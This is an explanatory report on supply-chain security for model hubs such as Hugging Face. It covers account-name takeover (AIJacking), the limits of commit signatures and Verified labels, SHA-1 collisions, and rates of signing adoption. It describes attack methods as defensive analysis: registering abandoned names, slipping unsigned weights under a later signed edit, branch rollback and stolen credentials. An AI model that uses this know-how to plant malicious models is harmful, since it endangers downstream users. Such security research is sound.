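If an impostor takes over a genuine publisher's old name, programs that already contain the name will request it again automatically, so the impostor does not need to persuade anyone to visit a new page.

Legit Security, a software security company, demonstrated the problem in *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted*, which Security Boulevard republished in October 2023 as *Legit Discovers “AI Jacking” Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform*. The researchers renamed one of their own accounts from "high-rep-account" to "new-high-rep-account". Hugging Face redirected requests for the old name to the new one, which it does to keep existing programs working. The researchers then found that a different account could register the old name, which ended the redirect. They called the attack AIJacking.

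To find real accounts with this weakness, the researchers needed a list of names that publishers had stopped using. Hugging Face had no public archive of these names, so the researchers used the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of websites. They collected model names from several dates going back to 2020 and requested each model from Hugging Face. A redirect meant that the model had moved, and the researchers then checked whether its owner had changed its name. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, because the Wayback Machine had not saved every page.

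One of these accounts was ai-forever, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. It was previously called sberbank-ai, and the researchers took over that old name. Hugging Face told them that it already had an internal mechanism to retire popular names so that no one could register them again. The mechanism had not retired sberbank-ai. After the researchers reported the name, Hugging Face added it to its blocklist by hand, but did not tell them whether it had also changed the mechanism.

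Saraf and Balassiano, working for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that strangers could still register the names of deleted accounts two years later. If the owner only deleted the account, programs that request its models receive an error until somebody registers the name again, which gives a developer some chance to notice the danger. If the owner transferred the models first, the redirect hides the deletion, and the programs later begin to receive the attacker's files without interruption.

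Two more cases come from forum threads. In *Claiming inactive username*, a user asked for the name of an account that seemed inactive and was told that Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. In the other thread, MaxwellMeyer had named a personal account PramaLLC and later wanted that name for a company's organisation. Users could change their account name only once, so MaxwellMeyer could not free the name alone. A respondent who could rename accounts renamed it for them.

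| What happened to the old account | Can somebody else register its name? | What programs receive before that happens |
|---|---|---|
| The owner stopped using it | No | The original files |
| The owner renamed it | Yes, unless Hugging Face has retired the name | The original files, through a redirect |
| The owner deleted it | Yes, in Unit 42's tests | An error |
| The owner transferred the models, then deleted it | Yes, according to Unit 42 | The original files, through a redirect |

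An abandoned name is most dangerous when other services and projects still refer to it. Saraf and Balassiano took over models listed on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On Vertex AI, they reached an isolated environment with limited rights inside Google's cloud. On Azure, they gained the rights of the endpoint (the service that runs the model) and described this as a first foothold in the customer's own cloud environment. They removed their code from the models after each demonstration.

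The researchers also searched GitHub for software that fetches models from Hugging Face and checked whether the owners of those models still existed. Thousands of projects, some of them well known, referred to names that an attacker could register. In one popular project, the default model was under an abandoned name, so a user who did not choose a model would have received whatever was at that address. They found other references in model cards, documentation and example notebooks, from which people copy code. Kaggle, a Google site for data scientists, offered thousands of models from Hugging Face, and some of them had the same weakness.

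In response, Google introduced a daily scan. If the scan finds a model whose owner no longer exists, Google marks the model "verification unsuccessful" and customers cannot deploy it. But if an attacker registers a deleted name within hours, the next scan will find an existing owner and would need some other way to detect that the owner has changed.

Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face about their findings, but reported no specific change by either company and wrote that the risk remained. Hugging Face could remove most of that risk by never releasing a name that has belonged to a public model. Legit Security made a similar recommendation in 2023, that Hugging Face retire names as GitHub does. A complete ban on reusing names would inconvenience people like MaxwellMeyer, who wanted to move a name between accounts with the original owner's consent. An exception for such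 transfers would solve this, but staff would have to confirm that each request came from the original owner. Hugging Face has advised developers to request one exact commit, so that the download fails if somebody else takes over the name.

A missing organisation badge could be a warning in some of these cases. A new organisation has no badge until staff approve one, so an attacker who registered a verified publisher's old name would start without it. Someone who remembered the badge and visited the page might notice that it had gone. But a program that fetches the model by name would continue as before, and a missing badge would not be a warning if the original publisher had never been verified.

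## What does a signed commit prove?

A commit signature links a private key to the exact contents of a repository, including the weights, whereas an organisation badge is not tied to particular files. How much the signature proves to a downloader depends on who held the key, and on Hugging Face that may not have been the maintainer.

### From the signature to the weights

A maintainer who signs a commit signs its whole text: the hash of the main folder, the hash of the previous commit, the author and committer fields, and the message. When Priya, a maintainer of Translator_v1, signs a commit that adds a set of weights, Git inserts her signature into the commit as an extra field called `gpgsig`. Git includes the signature when it computes the commit's identifier, so removing or replacing her signature would create a new commit with a different identifier. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*,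 used the `gpgsig` field to find the signatures in a collection of 5.9 billion commits from public repositories.

The signed text does not contain the weights, but a series of hashes connects the two:

1. The signed text contains the hash of the main folder's listing.
2. The listing gives the name of each file and the hash of its contents. A subfolder has its own listing, which has its own hash.
3. One of the listed files is the pointer for the weights, and the SHA-256 hash inside it matches only one set of weights.

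A downloader must recompute each of these hashes to check the weights against the signature. If an intruder replaced the weights in Hugging Face's storage, the new weights' hash would not match the one in the pointer. The intruder could edit the pointer, but then the pointer's hash would not match the one in the listing. Changing the listing to match would change the signed text, and the intruder could not sign the new text without Priya's private key.

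Smaller files have no pointer. Hugging Face's upload library sorts files into "lfs" and "regular", as a copy of its code in GeneNetwork's *commit api* shows. LFS (Large File Storage) is the Git extension that introduced pointer files. Git stores regular files, such as configuration files and short scripts, directly in the repository, so only the hash in the folder's listing protects them.

### The weakness of SHA-1

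By default, Git hashes commits, folder listings and files with SHA-1, an older function than the SHA-256 in the pointer. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git's developers responded by adding a check that detects files built with the known methods for producing matching hashes.

The researchers had to construct both PDF files together. Nobody has publicly shown how to find a second file with the same SHA-1 hash as an existing one, so an outsider cannot use this weakness to replace a file that Priya wrote and signed. The risk is that a contributor prepares a harmless script and a harmful one with the same hash, waits for Priya to sign a commit containing the harmless one, and then tries to get the harmful one into storage. The contributor would also have to evade Git's check.

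Weights are harder to attack because the pointer identifies them by SHA-256. An attacker would need two pointers with the same SHA-1 hash, and pointers are short, fixed-format text files with little room for the random-looking data that such attacks require. But the commit signature covers the pointer only through its SHA-1 hash, so protecting the weights still depends partly on SHA-1. A model signature avoids this by signing strong hashes of the files directly.

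### How Hugging Face chooses a label

Hugging Face marks a signed commit "Verified" if the hub can verify the signature and "Unverified" if it cannot. An unsigned commit has no signing status.

Hugging Face's instructions cover only GPG, a free program for making keys and signatures, although Git and GitHub also accept other types of key. To get the Verified label, Priya has to upload her public key to her Hugging Face account. The email address in the key must match the one on her account, which she must have verified with Hugging Face.

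The email requirement matters because anyone who creates a GPG key can type any name and address into it, just as they can with a commit's author field. Without the requirement, an impostor could create a key in Priya's name, upload it to their own account and sign commits with it. A valid signature shows that the key matches the signature, but not who owns the key. In an example in Git's manual page on signatures, GPG reports a "good signature" from "Eris Discordia" and then warns that nothing indicates the signature belongs to its owner.

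The requirement is a problem for people who keep their email address private. In the forum thread *Allow huggingface noreply email in GPG keys*, a user complained that every address on a key had to be verified, so anyone who wanted to sign commits had to reveal a real address. The user asked Hugging Face to give its users a substitute address they could sign with, as GitHub does.

A Verified label on a commit that Priya signed herself therefore shows that the signer used a key registered to an account, and that the account's owner controlled a certain email address when Hugging Face verified it. Several people may still have used the key. Mockus found 86,929 keys that had each signed commits under exactly two author names. For 23,156 of them, about 27 per cent, neither the names nor the email addresses were similar enough to suggest one person, so Mockus concluded that two people shared the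 key. Some of these pairs may be one person with two unrelated online identities, so the true percentage could be lower.

Hugging Face's instructions tell users to set Git's email address to the one on their Hugging Face account, but don't explain whether the hub compares the address in the commit with the address on the key. They also don't explain which label a commit would receive if Priya signed it with a colleague's name in the author field. GitHub labels such a commit "Partially verified" if the colleague has turned on a setting called vigilant mode. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, the label means that the signature does not guarantee the author's consent.

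The Unverified label is also hard to interpret. A maintainer who forgot to upload their public key would get it, and so would an impostor who signed with an unknown key. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) could not determine why signatures on Hugging Face failed, because the hub shows only whether its check succeeded.

An impostor can avoid the Unverified label by not signing. A commit with Priya's name in the author field and no signature has no label, so it looks like any other unsigned commit. On GitHub, Priya could turn on vigilant mode, which marks every unsigned commit under her name as Unverified, including any of her own that she forgot to sign. Hugging Face documents no equivalent, so a missing label on a commit in her name is a warning only to people who know that she always signs.

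### Three commits to one model

Because a commit records the whole repository, a signature can cover files that the signer never opened. Suppose Translator_v1 has the following history, and its maintainers pushed all three commits with Git from their own computers.

| Commit | Signer | Change | Weights in the snapshot | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Priya | Adds the first weights | First set | Verified |
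| B | Nobody | Replaces the weights | Second set | None |
| C | Tom | Corrects the description | Second set | Verified |

Tom changed only a few words in the model card, but the text he signed contains the hash of the main folder, and that folder includes the pointer to the second set of weights. His signature therefore covers those weights as well as his correction. He may never have tested the weights, and he could have signed C without having them on his computer, because Git needs only the pointer to create the commit.

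Schorlemmer and colleagues, by contrast, write that signing commits on Hugging Face ensures only that the *changes* to a model are authentic, and that mixing signed and unsigned commits weakens the guarantee for the model as a whole. The first claim is wrong about the cryptography, because Tom's signature covers the full snapshot at C rather than the difference between B and C. If somebody replaced the second set of weights after Tom signed, a downloader who checked all the hashes for C would discover it, even though nobody had signed the commit that introduced those weights.

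The claim is more convincing as a description of what Tom meant to approve. He presumably wanted to vouch for his correction, and nobody should treat his signature as a review of the weights. The researchers are also right that the unsigned commit weakens the evidence. C contains the hash of B, so Tom's signature also fixes B's text, including the name in its author field. That shows the name has not changed since Tom signed, but whoever created B could have typed any name.

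A rule that accepts a model whenever its newest commit is Verified would therefore accept the second set of weights. An attacker could push bad weights unsigned and wait for an honest maintainer to sign an unrelated edit. A downloader should instead find the last commit that changed the weight file, here B, and check whether a maintainer signed that commit.

A company could also require signatures on every commit, as GitHub's branch rules allow. GitHub would then have refused the unsigned commit B, and Tom could not have built on it. On Hugging Face, the maintainers would have to notice that B was unsigned themselves, and Tom would have to check the recent history before signing anything.

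### What a valid signature leaves open

The signed text does not record which account pushed the commit. Priya could sign a commit and send it to Tom, who could push it from his account a month later, and her signature would still be valid. The signature would show that she signed those contents, but not that she decided to publish them. This matters if she signed an experimental version that she never meant to release.

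The signed text also doesn't name the repository. An impostor could copy the entire history of Translator_v1 into their own repository, and the copied commits would keep their genuine signatures. They might also keep their Verified labels, because Hugging Face's rule depends on the key and the signer's account, and the documentation doesn't tie the label to a particular repository.

Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, suggest that people could detect malicious copies by looking for signatures, because an attacker cannot get a Verified label on a commit that impersonates someone who uses vigilant mode. This works for a new commit under the victim's name but not for old commits that the victim really signed. An attacker could also avoid the check by adding the harmful files in a single new commit under an invented name.

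On GitHub, a commit can appear under a repository's web address even if the maintainers never accepted it, because the repository can share stored commits with its forks, which are copies that other users make to work on separately. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows such a commit under the address of `actions/checkout`, a widely used GitHub tool. The commit bears the name of Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel, but somebody else created it in a fork.

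A valid signature also does not prove that a commit is the newest, because no commit signature covers the position of the main branch. Suppose Priya signs and releases weights with a serious fault, then signs a corrected set a week later. An attacker with write access then moves the main branch back to the faulty version. Everyone who downloads the model now gets the faulty weights, and every signature check succeeds because Priya signed them. The only sign of the attack is that the newer commit is missing from the branch, which a new user would have no reason to notice.

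Sharma and Kancherla describe research by Torres-Arias and colleagues into attacks of this type, which manipulate Git's branches and tags (fixed labels for particular versions) without changing the commits, and can leave no trace in the repository. Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed that developers keep a signed log of their actions. The log would let a downloader see that Priya had moved the branch to the corrected version and that nobody had signed a decision to move it back. Hugging Face's instructions for signing commits don't describe such a log.

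The times in a commit are weak evidence of when it was made, because Git takes them from the signer's computer. Priya's signature shows that nobody has altered them since she signed, but she could have set her clock to any date beforehand.

Nor does a signature, any more than a permission or a badge, show that the weights are safe.

### Commits that a website signs

When Priya works in Git on her own computer, her signing program uses a private key that stays there. If she edits a file on a website, the website's server usually creates the commit, and it does not have her key. The website's operator can leave such commits unsigned or sign them with its own key.

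When a user makes a commit on GitHub's website, GitHub signs it with its own key and labels it Verified. According to Sharma and Kancherla, such a commit names the user as the author and GitHub as the committer, so a careful reader can tell who signed it. GitHub also publishes the public key, so anyone can check the signature.

This one key accounts for much of the signing on GitHub. Mockus linked it to 30.4 million author names. Of the 62.6 million authors in the collection, 50.3 per cent had no personal key but appeared on commits that a platform had signed, and only 0.74 per cent had used a personal key. A Verified label on a commit by an unfamiliar GitHub author is therefore much more likely to come from GitHub's key than from the author's.

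GitHub does not sign every commit created through its website. A maintainer who accepts a pull request can "rebase" it, which recreates the contributor's commits on top of the current version. GitHub adds these new commits without a signature, because it does not have the contributor's key and does not consider itself the creator of the commits.

GitLab, another host for source code, also signs commits made on its website with its own key and publishes the public key, according to its *Signed commits*. A program that creates commits through GitLab's interface could previously name any author, but once an administrator turns on signing, GitLab rejects such a commit if the author's name and address differ from those of the user who sent the request. The signature then shows that GitLab matched the named author to an account.

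Whether Hugging Face signs commits in this way is harder to establish, because its signing instructions cover only commits that users create with Git. They do not mention a key belonging to Hugging Face. But the labels on real commits suggest that it has one:

- HuggingFaceDocBuilder, an automated account that updates documentation, had no labels on its commits in an earlier part of its history from August 2023. In a later copy, Hugging Face's *Commit History* from 2024, all of its commits were verified.
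- In another model's commit history, three people had made commits with the message "Update README.md", which is typical of edits on the website. Only the newest had a label.
- In the history of a Hugging Face application, commits from March and April 2024 were verified although each named two people. Their messages ended in pull request numbers, which suggests that somebody had accepted them on the website.
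- The test repository that a member of staff squashed into a single commit also showed a Verified label, and squashing is something that a user can ask the hub to do.

The simplest explanation for these examples is that Hugging Face began signing the commits its own servers create. Each example has another possible explanation. The automated account's operators could have given it a key, for instance, and the person who made the newest README edit could have started signing. But it would be a coincidence if all these people had set up GPG at about the same time.

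Schorlemmer and colleagues found signatures on only about 1,240 of the two million commits they examined from 2023. The number would surely have been much higher if Hugging Face had signed all website commits that year, so it probably began doing so between the end of 2023 and late March 2024.

Anyone could test this explanation by cloning repositories from several unrelated publishers and comparing the signatures on commits made through the website. Mockus notes that a GPG signature contains an identifier for the key that made it, which people can read without the public key. If the identifiers were all the same, the key would almost certainly belong to Hugging Face.

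Uploads through Hugging Face's software library probably work the same way. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes an older method in which the library hashes the files, sends them over the web and creates a commit. None of these steps involves the user's signing key. If the automated account uses the library, its labels would fit this explanation, but Hugging Face has not documented whether it signs such uploads.

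If Hugging Face does sign these commits, the Verified label shows only that the hub accepted a request made with valid credentials for the account. Those could be a logged-in browser session, an access token or the temporary credential that an automated build job receives. The hub had already checked the credentials before allowing the change, so its signature would add no evidence about who was responsible. A person using Priya's stolen token could get the same label as Priya.

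In the three-commit example, if the person who replaced the weights in B had used the website, B would probably be Verified like the other two commits. A downloader who looked only at the labels could not tell weights that Priya had signed with her own key from weights that anyone with access to an account had uploaded.

A hub's signature could still reveal a later change to the files, even on a copy stored elsewhere, as long as the intruder did not also control the hub's signing key. But it cannot protect against a hub that alters the files before signing. Schorlemmer and colleagues make this objection to registries that sign packages on behalf of maintainers, and Sharma and Kancherla describe the same danger on GitHub. If a user edited a file on the website, an intruder who controlled GitHub's servers could add another change before GitHub signed the commit, and it would still be marked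 Verified. Sharma and Kancherla discuss a browser extension by Afzali and colleagues that prevents this by signing the edit on the user's computer before it reaches the server.

Hugging Face could make its labels more informative by using separate ones for "signed with the maintainer's key" and "created on Hugging Face". Its documentation currently defines a single Verified status and explains only how users can get it with their own keys.

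### Repeating the check without Hugging Face's label

A downloader needs the signer's public key to check a signature on their own computer. GitHub publishes each user's GPG keys at a web address made from the username. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked whether Hugging Face had a similar place. The answer was that it did not, and that the company had discussed the idea but had no date for it.

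The user explained that this caused Git's own verification command to give a different result from the website. Hugging Face might mark a commit Verified because it had the key, while Git on the user's computer, which lacked the key, could not confirm the same signature on the same files.

Schorlemmer and colleagues had the same problem when they measured the quality of signatures on Hugging Face. They found few of the keys they needed on public key servers, where people can publish their keys, and Hugging Face's engineers declined their request for access to the keys. So they counted a signature as good if Hugging Face's website marked it Verified. Their results for Hugging Face therefore depend on the company's own check, whereas they checked the signatures themselves for PyPI and Maven Central, the main registries of Python and Java packages.

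Hugging Face does not appear to have changed this. Its signing instructions in September 2026 explained how to upload a public key but not where others could find it. They did mention that a maintainer can prove authorship with GPG and a key server, so Priya could publish her key on a key server or on her company's website. A downloader could then check her signatures without relying on Hugging Face's label, if they had good reason to believe the published key was hers.

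If a maintainer has not published their public key elsewhere, an outsider has to trust Hugging Face's "Verified" label. An intruder who controlled the hub's servers could display that label beside any commit, and most visitors would have no way to discover that the signature was false or missing. Keeping public keys unpublished adds little security, because they are meant to be shared and cannot be used to sign. It may protect users' privacy, since a GPG key includes an email address, but Hugging Face could let each user choose whether to publish theirs.

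### Expired and revoked keys

The owner of a GPG key can set an expiry date for it, and can revoke it earlier if they stop using it or somebody steals it. Old commits keep the signatures made with the key, so a hub's operators have to decide what to display beside them.

GitHub has twice changed which signed commits it treats as verified. It originally marked every commit from an expired or revoked key as Unverified, even those the owner had signed while the key was valid. GitHub's *Improved verification of historic Git commit signatures* (2022) described this as causing unnecessary concern. From then on, GitHub displayed such commits as Verified unless the key was compromised.

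GitHub used to check a commit's signature each time somebody viewed it. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* explains that a service outage or a change of keys could therefore make a good commit appear Unverified. GitHub began checking each signature once, when a user pushed the commit, and storing the result with the time of the check. For older commits, it stores the result the next time it verifies the signature. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024) confirms that commits keep their status even if the signer revokes the key or leaves the organisation.

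The permanent record has a serious drawback when somebody steals a key. Suppose a thief copies Priya's signing key on 1 June and uses it to sign a harmful commit that reaches GitHub on 5 June. Priya revokes the key on 10 June, but the commit remains Verified because GitHub had already checked it. The announcement of the permanent record does not repeat the 2022 exception for compromised keys, and GitHub tells organisations they may need to manage the state of their keys themselves.

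Going back to the original rule would make the thief's commit Unverified, but also every commit Priya had ever signed with that key. A downloader couldn't tell them apart by the dates in the commits, because the thief could have backdated the harmful one to May. GitHub's record helps because GitHub sets the time of the check. A commit that it verified in May must have existed before the theft, while anything it first verified from 1 June onwards deserves a closer look.

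Key expiry causes similar uncertainty. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that 16.8 per cent of signatures from expired keys on Maven Central, and 11.4 per cent on PyPI, dated from after the expiry. Those signatures were never valid, so not every signature from an expired key was good when the maintainer made it. The researchers also caution that there is no definitive way to tell whether a signature was made before or after its key expired.

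Hugging Face's signing instructions do not cover expiry, revocation, or what happens to existing Verified labels when a user deletes a key or changes their account email address. If Hugging Face checks signatures each time it displays them, a maintainer who replaced an old key could lose the label on years of commits. If it stores the result permanently, a thief's commits could keep the label after the maintainer had revoked the key. Users could find out which method it uses by signing a commit in a test repository and then deleting the key. They would also need a time recorded by the hub to separate good commits from bad ones after a theft, and the instructions do not mention one.

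## How many publishers use verification and signing?

Badges and signatures protect downloaders only if publishers use them. In the most recent full counts for Hugging Face, from 2022 and 2023, very few did. The hub then had tens or hundreds of thousands of models and now has more than two million, so these counts may not describe current practice.

### Hugging Face in August 2022

The earlier count comes from a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues, who tried to copy the history of every model repository on the hub on 15 and 16 August 2022. About 0.3 per cent of the copies failed, probably because owners were renaming repositories at the time. Of the 63,182 repositories copied, 132 (0.21 per cent) contained signed commits. A repository counted even if it had just one signed commit, so the result does not measure how regularly maintainers signed.

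The researchers also collected data from the web pages of 6,243 organisations and found that 199 (3.19 per cent) had a badge for verifying a domain. Only two of those 199 had any repository with signed commits.

The organisation count gives a student group with one test model the same weight as Google. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads. If large publishers were more likely to have badges, the 199 organisations could have supplied far more than 3 per cent of downloads, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure this.

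They had good reason to worry about the low number of badges, though. The 12 engineers they interviewed, who had reused models from the hub, commonly chose models from leading technology companies. An impostor could exploit this by releasing a model under a well-known company's name, using a combination of model design and training data that nobody had published yet.

### Four registries compared

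Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three software registries that treated signing differently. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005. PyPI allowed signatures but began to discourage them in 2018. Docker Hub, which distributes programs packaged with everything they need to run, has its own signing tool. Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing.

The study covered 2015 to 2023. To follow maintainers over time, the researchers kept only packages with at least five versions, or five commits on Hugging Face. They also left out Hugging Face models that users need permission to download. These filters reduced the number of models from 559,517 to 128,338. For Maven, they took a random sample of 49,959 packages, because checking every file would have required too much downloading.

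| Registry | Signed, 2015–2023 | Signed, 2023 only | Sound signatures, 2015–2023 | Sound signatures, 2023 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 94.1% | 97.1% | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| PyPI | 1.2% | 0.2% | 50.2% | 48.4% |
| Docker Hub | 2.5% | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20.2% | 23.9% |

The last two columns are percentages of signed items, not of everything on the registry. On Hugging Face in 2023, only 296 signatures passed the check, or about one for every 6,800 commits.

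### What "sound" means on each registry

The quality figures are less comparable than they appear in the table. For PyPI and Maven, the researchers ran GPG on each signature, which requires the signer's public key. They looked for the keys on four public key servers, the only reliable ones of the eight they tried. If none of the four had the key, they counted the signature as a failure. Problems with keys caused more than 99 per cent of the failures on both registries in 2023.

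The researchers also counted a signature as a failure if its key had since expired or been revoked, even if the key was valid when the maintainer signed. Signatures with expired keys made up 23.0 per cent of all signatures on Maven, and about five-sixths of them predated the expiry. Counting those earlier signatures as valid would raise Maven's result from 68.5 to about 88 per cent, and the same adjustment would raise PyPI's from 50.2 to about 64 per cent. GitHub's permanent verification records continue to treat a signature as valid after its key expires or is revoked.

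Outsiders can find few of the public keys used on Hugging Face, so the researchers had to rely on the website's labels. The Hugging Face figure therefore measures whether the company could check a signature, while the Maven and PyPI figures measure whether an outsider could. Hugging Face's 20.2 per cent would almost certainly have been lower if the researchers had held it to the same standard as Maven.

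The labels do not show why 76.1 per cent of signatures on Hugging Face failed in 2023. Some may have failed because of maintainers' mistakes, and others because GitHub had made them with its own key. If someone copied a repository from GitHub to Hugging Face, GitHub's signatures would come with it, and Hugging Face would have no user account to match them to. Nobody has tested this second explanation, but the key identifiers in the signatures would show whether it is right.

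Docker Hub has a perfect score because its tool does not let anyone upload a faulty signature. The researchers could therefore measure only whether a signature existed.

### Rules, tools and news of attacks

Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied what makes maintainers sign. They could not randomly assign maintainers to registries, so they compared the registries and looked for changes in the daily signing rate after particular events.

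Making signing compulsory had the clearest effect on how many publishers signed. Maven and PyPI used the same kind of signature, but nearly everyone signed on Maven, where it was compulsory, and hardly anyone did on PyPI. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell. On Docker Hub, signing increased in early 2020, a few months after the site began to show more information about each version of an image.

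The Docker Hub evidence is weaker because that update was not specifically about signing. The statistical test also found a significant change on Docker Hub after PyPI's 2018 decision, although a change to a Python website is unlikely to have influenced people who publish on Docker Hub. The researchers noted that this effect was small and had no clear long-term trend. The result suggests that the test can pick up coincidences.

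Docker Hub's tool seems to have improved the quality of signatures but not their number, since maintainers signed only 1.0 per cent of image versions in 2023. This finding comes from a single registry.

News of attacks had no visible effect on signing. In April 2019, a breach of Docker Hub forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing there did not rise noticeably until about nine months later. Neither the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest attacks on a software supply chain, nor the government guidance that followed led to more signing on any of the registries.

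The researchers left Hugging Face out of these before-and-after tests because it had too few signatures. They also point out that many model publishers there are themselves researchers, who have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices. A signing rule might therefore meet more resistance on Hugging Face than it did on Maven.

Maintainers who had signed once were much more likely to sign again. On Docker Hub, the probability of a signature was 88.3 per cent for images with an earlier signed version, compared with 2.47 per cent overall. On Hugging Face, the equivalent figures were 15.1 and 0.07 per cent. The researchers conclude that setting up signing is the main obstacle. But people who choose to sign once may care more about security than others, in which case helping everyone with the set-up would raise signing rates by less than these differences.

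### Counts since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 count of all verified organisations on Hugging Face, of signed commits there, or of signed model releases across hubs. NVIDIA does, however, sign models in its own catalogue.

The closest recent figure comes from Hugging Face, which says that more than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts by March 2026. That is more than 150 companies, compared with 199 verified organisations of every kind in 2022, so badges have probably become much more common among big businesses. But independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, and those who publish from personal accounts cannot get a badge.

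A new count of signed commits could not rely on the Verified label, because Hugging Face probably signs many commits itself. It seems to sign uploads made through its Python library, since seven such uploads in a row have the label in one application's commit history.

The share of GitHub commits with valid signatures is much lower when users' signatures are separated from the host's. Sharma and Kancherla examined 869,437 commits from 60 popular repositories between April 2020 and December 2024, and found valid signatures on 33.27 per cent. After they removed commits by automated accounts and commits made on GitHub's website, 9.65 per cent of the remaining 399,520 had valid signatures. In the repository for the database program Redis, the number of validly signed commits fell from 2,784 to one.

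The 15 machine-learning repositories in the study had a signing rate of 2.55 per cent, the lowest of the four fields covered, compared with 28.35 per cent for security software. They included Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. These repositories contain code, so the result does not show how often people sign model weights, but many of the same engineers publish both.

A useful count of signatures on Hugging Face would group them by signing key and list the hub's own key separately from users' keys. It would also show how many of the commits that changed weights had a user's signature, since a signed correction to a model card matters much less. For verification badges, a useful measure would be the share of downloads that comes from verified organisations.

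### Why a missing signature is a poor warning

If most maintainers signed, an unsigned commit would look suspicious. If we assume for simplicity that attackers never sign, finding that a commit is unsigned multiplies the odds that it is malicious by 1 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of honest commits that are signed.

| Case | Share of honest versions signed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
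| Any commit on Hugging Face, 2015–2023 | 0.07% | 1.0007 |
| Hugging Face model with an earlier signed commit | 15.1% | 1.2 |
| Docker Hub image with an earlier signed version | 88.3% | 8.5 |
| A maintainer who signs 99 commits in 100 | 99% | 100 |

Suppose that one commit in 10,000 is malicious. On Hugging Face as a whole, learning that a commit was unsigned would have barely changed that estimate. For the maintainer who almost always signs, it would raise the probability to about one in 100, enough to justify a phone call before using the new weights. A missing signature is therefore useful only to someone who knows how often a particular publisher signs. It would be even less useful if the attacker could sign commits too.

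The Unverified label was hardly a better warning in 2023, because about three-quarters of signed commits had it. In 2022, a missing badge was also weak evidence that an organisation was fake. Only 3.19 per cent of organisations were verified, so by the same calculation a missing badge would have multiplied the odds by only 1.03.

Few developers seem to look for evidence of a model's origin. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for code that used any of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged as unsafe in a public database, and found references to 3,757 of them. They then analysed 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns in how developers loaded the models, and none of the patterns included a check on where a model came from.

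These developers had all chosen flagged models, so they may have been less careful than most. The method also relies on common patterns, so it could miss a rare check or one that a company carries out before the code runs. But if most downloaders behave this way, maintainers gain little by signing, and downloaders have little reason to start checking while so few maintainers sign.

### Should a hub make signing compulsory?

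Requiring signatures could break this deadlock. Schorlemmer and colleagues recommend that other registries follow Maven in doing so, since the requirement does not appear to have made Maven less popular. They predict that signatures would be both common and sound if a registry made signing compulsory and provided a good tool for it, though none of the four registries had tried this. With such a rule, the hub could automatically reject unsigned uploads, and downloaders would not have to notice a missing signature.

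PyPI stopped promoting signatures in 2018 and removed support for new ones in May 2023. Two days before the removal, an engineer named Woodruff published *PGP signatures on PyPI: worse than useless*, which found that many signatures could not be verified because the public keys were missing. PyPI lost little protection by ending the feature, since few files were signed and about half of those signatures failed the researchers' checks. Its experience is a strong argument against optional signatures that nobody maintains, but it does not show that mandatory signing would fail.

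Maintainers complied with Maven's signing requirement, but in 2023 the researchers could not find the public key for 7.3 per cent of signatures. A rule that checks only whether a signature is present can produce many that downloaders cannot verify. Hugging Face would have to publish its users' keys before a signing requirement could help anyone outside the company.

Signing would also have drawbacks for maintainers. Sharma and Kancherla describe a set-up that involves command-line tools, choices about encryption and often a separate key for each computer. Some programs make this easier. GitKraken, a graphical program for Git, can generate a key from a user's profile. On Hugging Face, a maintainer would also have to reveal a verified email address, which a user complained about in *Allow huggingface noreply email in GPG keys*. Teams that upload models automatically would need to give their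 build service a signing key, adding another secret that someone could steal.

Hugging Face could avoid nearly all of these burdens by signing every upload itself, but the signatures would add nothing to its existing check of the uploader's credentials. GitHub's optional rule requiring signatures on protected branches already has this weakness, because GitHub signs the commits that users make on its website, and those commits count as verified.

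Requiring every hobbyist on Hugging Face to manage a key would be hard to justify when half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads. A better first step would be to let any organisation require signatures on its own repositories, and to require them for the most downloaded models. A rule for 200 models would cover about half of all downloads, and many of their publishers have staff who could manage the keys. Under that rule, any commit that changes the weights should have to be signed with a maintainer's own key. Otherwise, uploading through the website would satisfy the rule, even if the uploader had stolen a publisher's password.

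## What can someone do with a stolen maintainer account?

The damage depends on what the thief has taken, because an access token, a browser session and a signing key each give different rights. A maintainer who keeps all three on one laptop could lose them together. Suppose Priya has the write role in AIOrg, a verified organisation that owns Translator_v1, and signs her commits with her own key. The table shows what permissions, the organisation badge and commit signatures would still do after each theft. Hugging Face has not confirmed the entries marked "probably", which are deduced from its documented rules.

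| What the thief has | What permissions still prevent | What happens to the badge | What signatures still reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's read token | Every change | It stays, and the thief cannot publish under it | Nothing, because the thief cannot push a commit |
| Priya's write token | Changes to repositories that Priya cannot change | It stays above the thief's files | Priya's key did not sign the commit, though the hub probably labels a web upload Verified |
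| Priya's logged-in session | The same, and control of the organisation's settings | It stays above the thief's files | The same, but the thief can probably register a new key and sign with it |
| An administrator's session | Almost nothing within the organisation | It stays above the thief's files | The same as for Priya's session |
| Priya's signing key alone | Every direct change to AIOrg's repositories | It is missing from copies the thief publishes elsewhere | Nothing, because the thief's commits match Priya's key |
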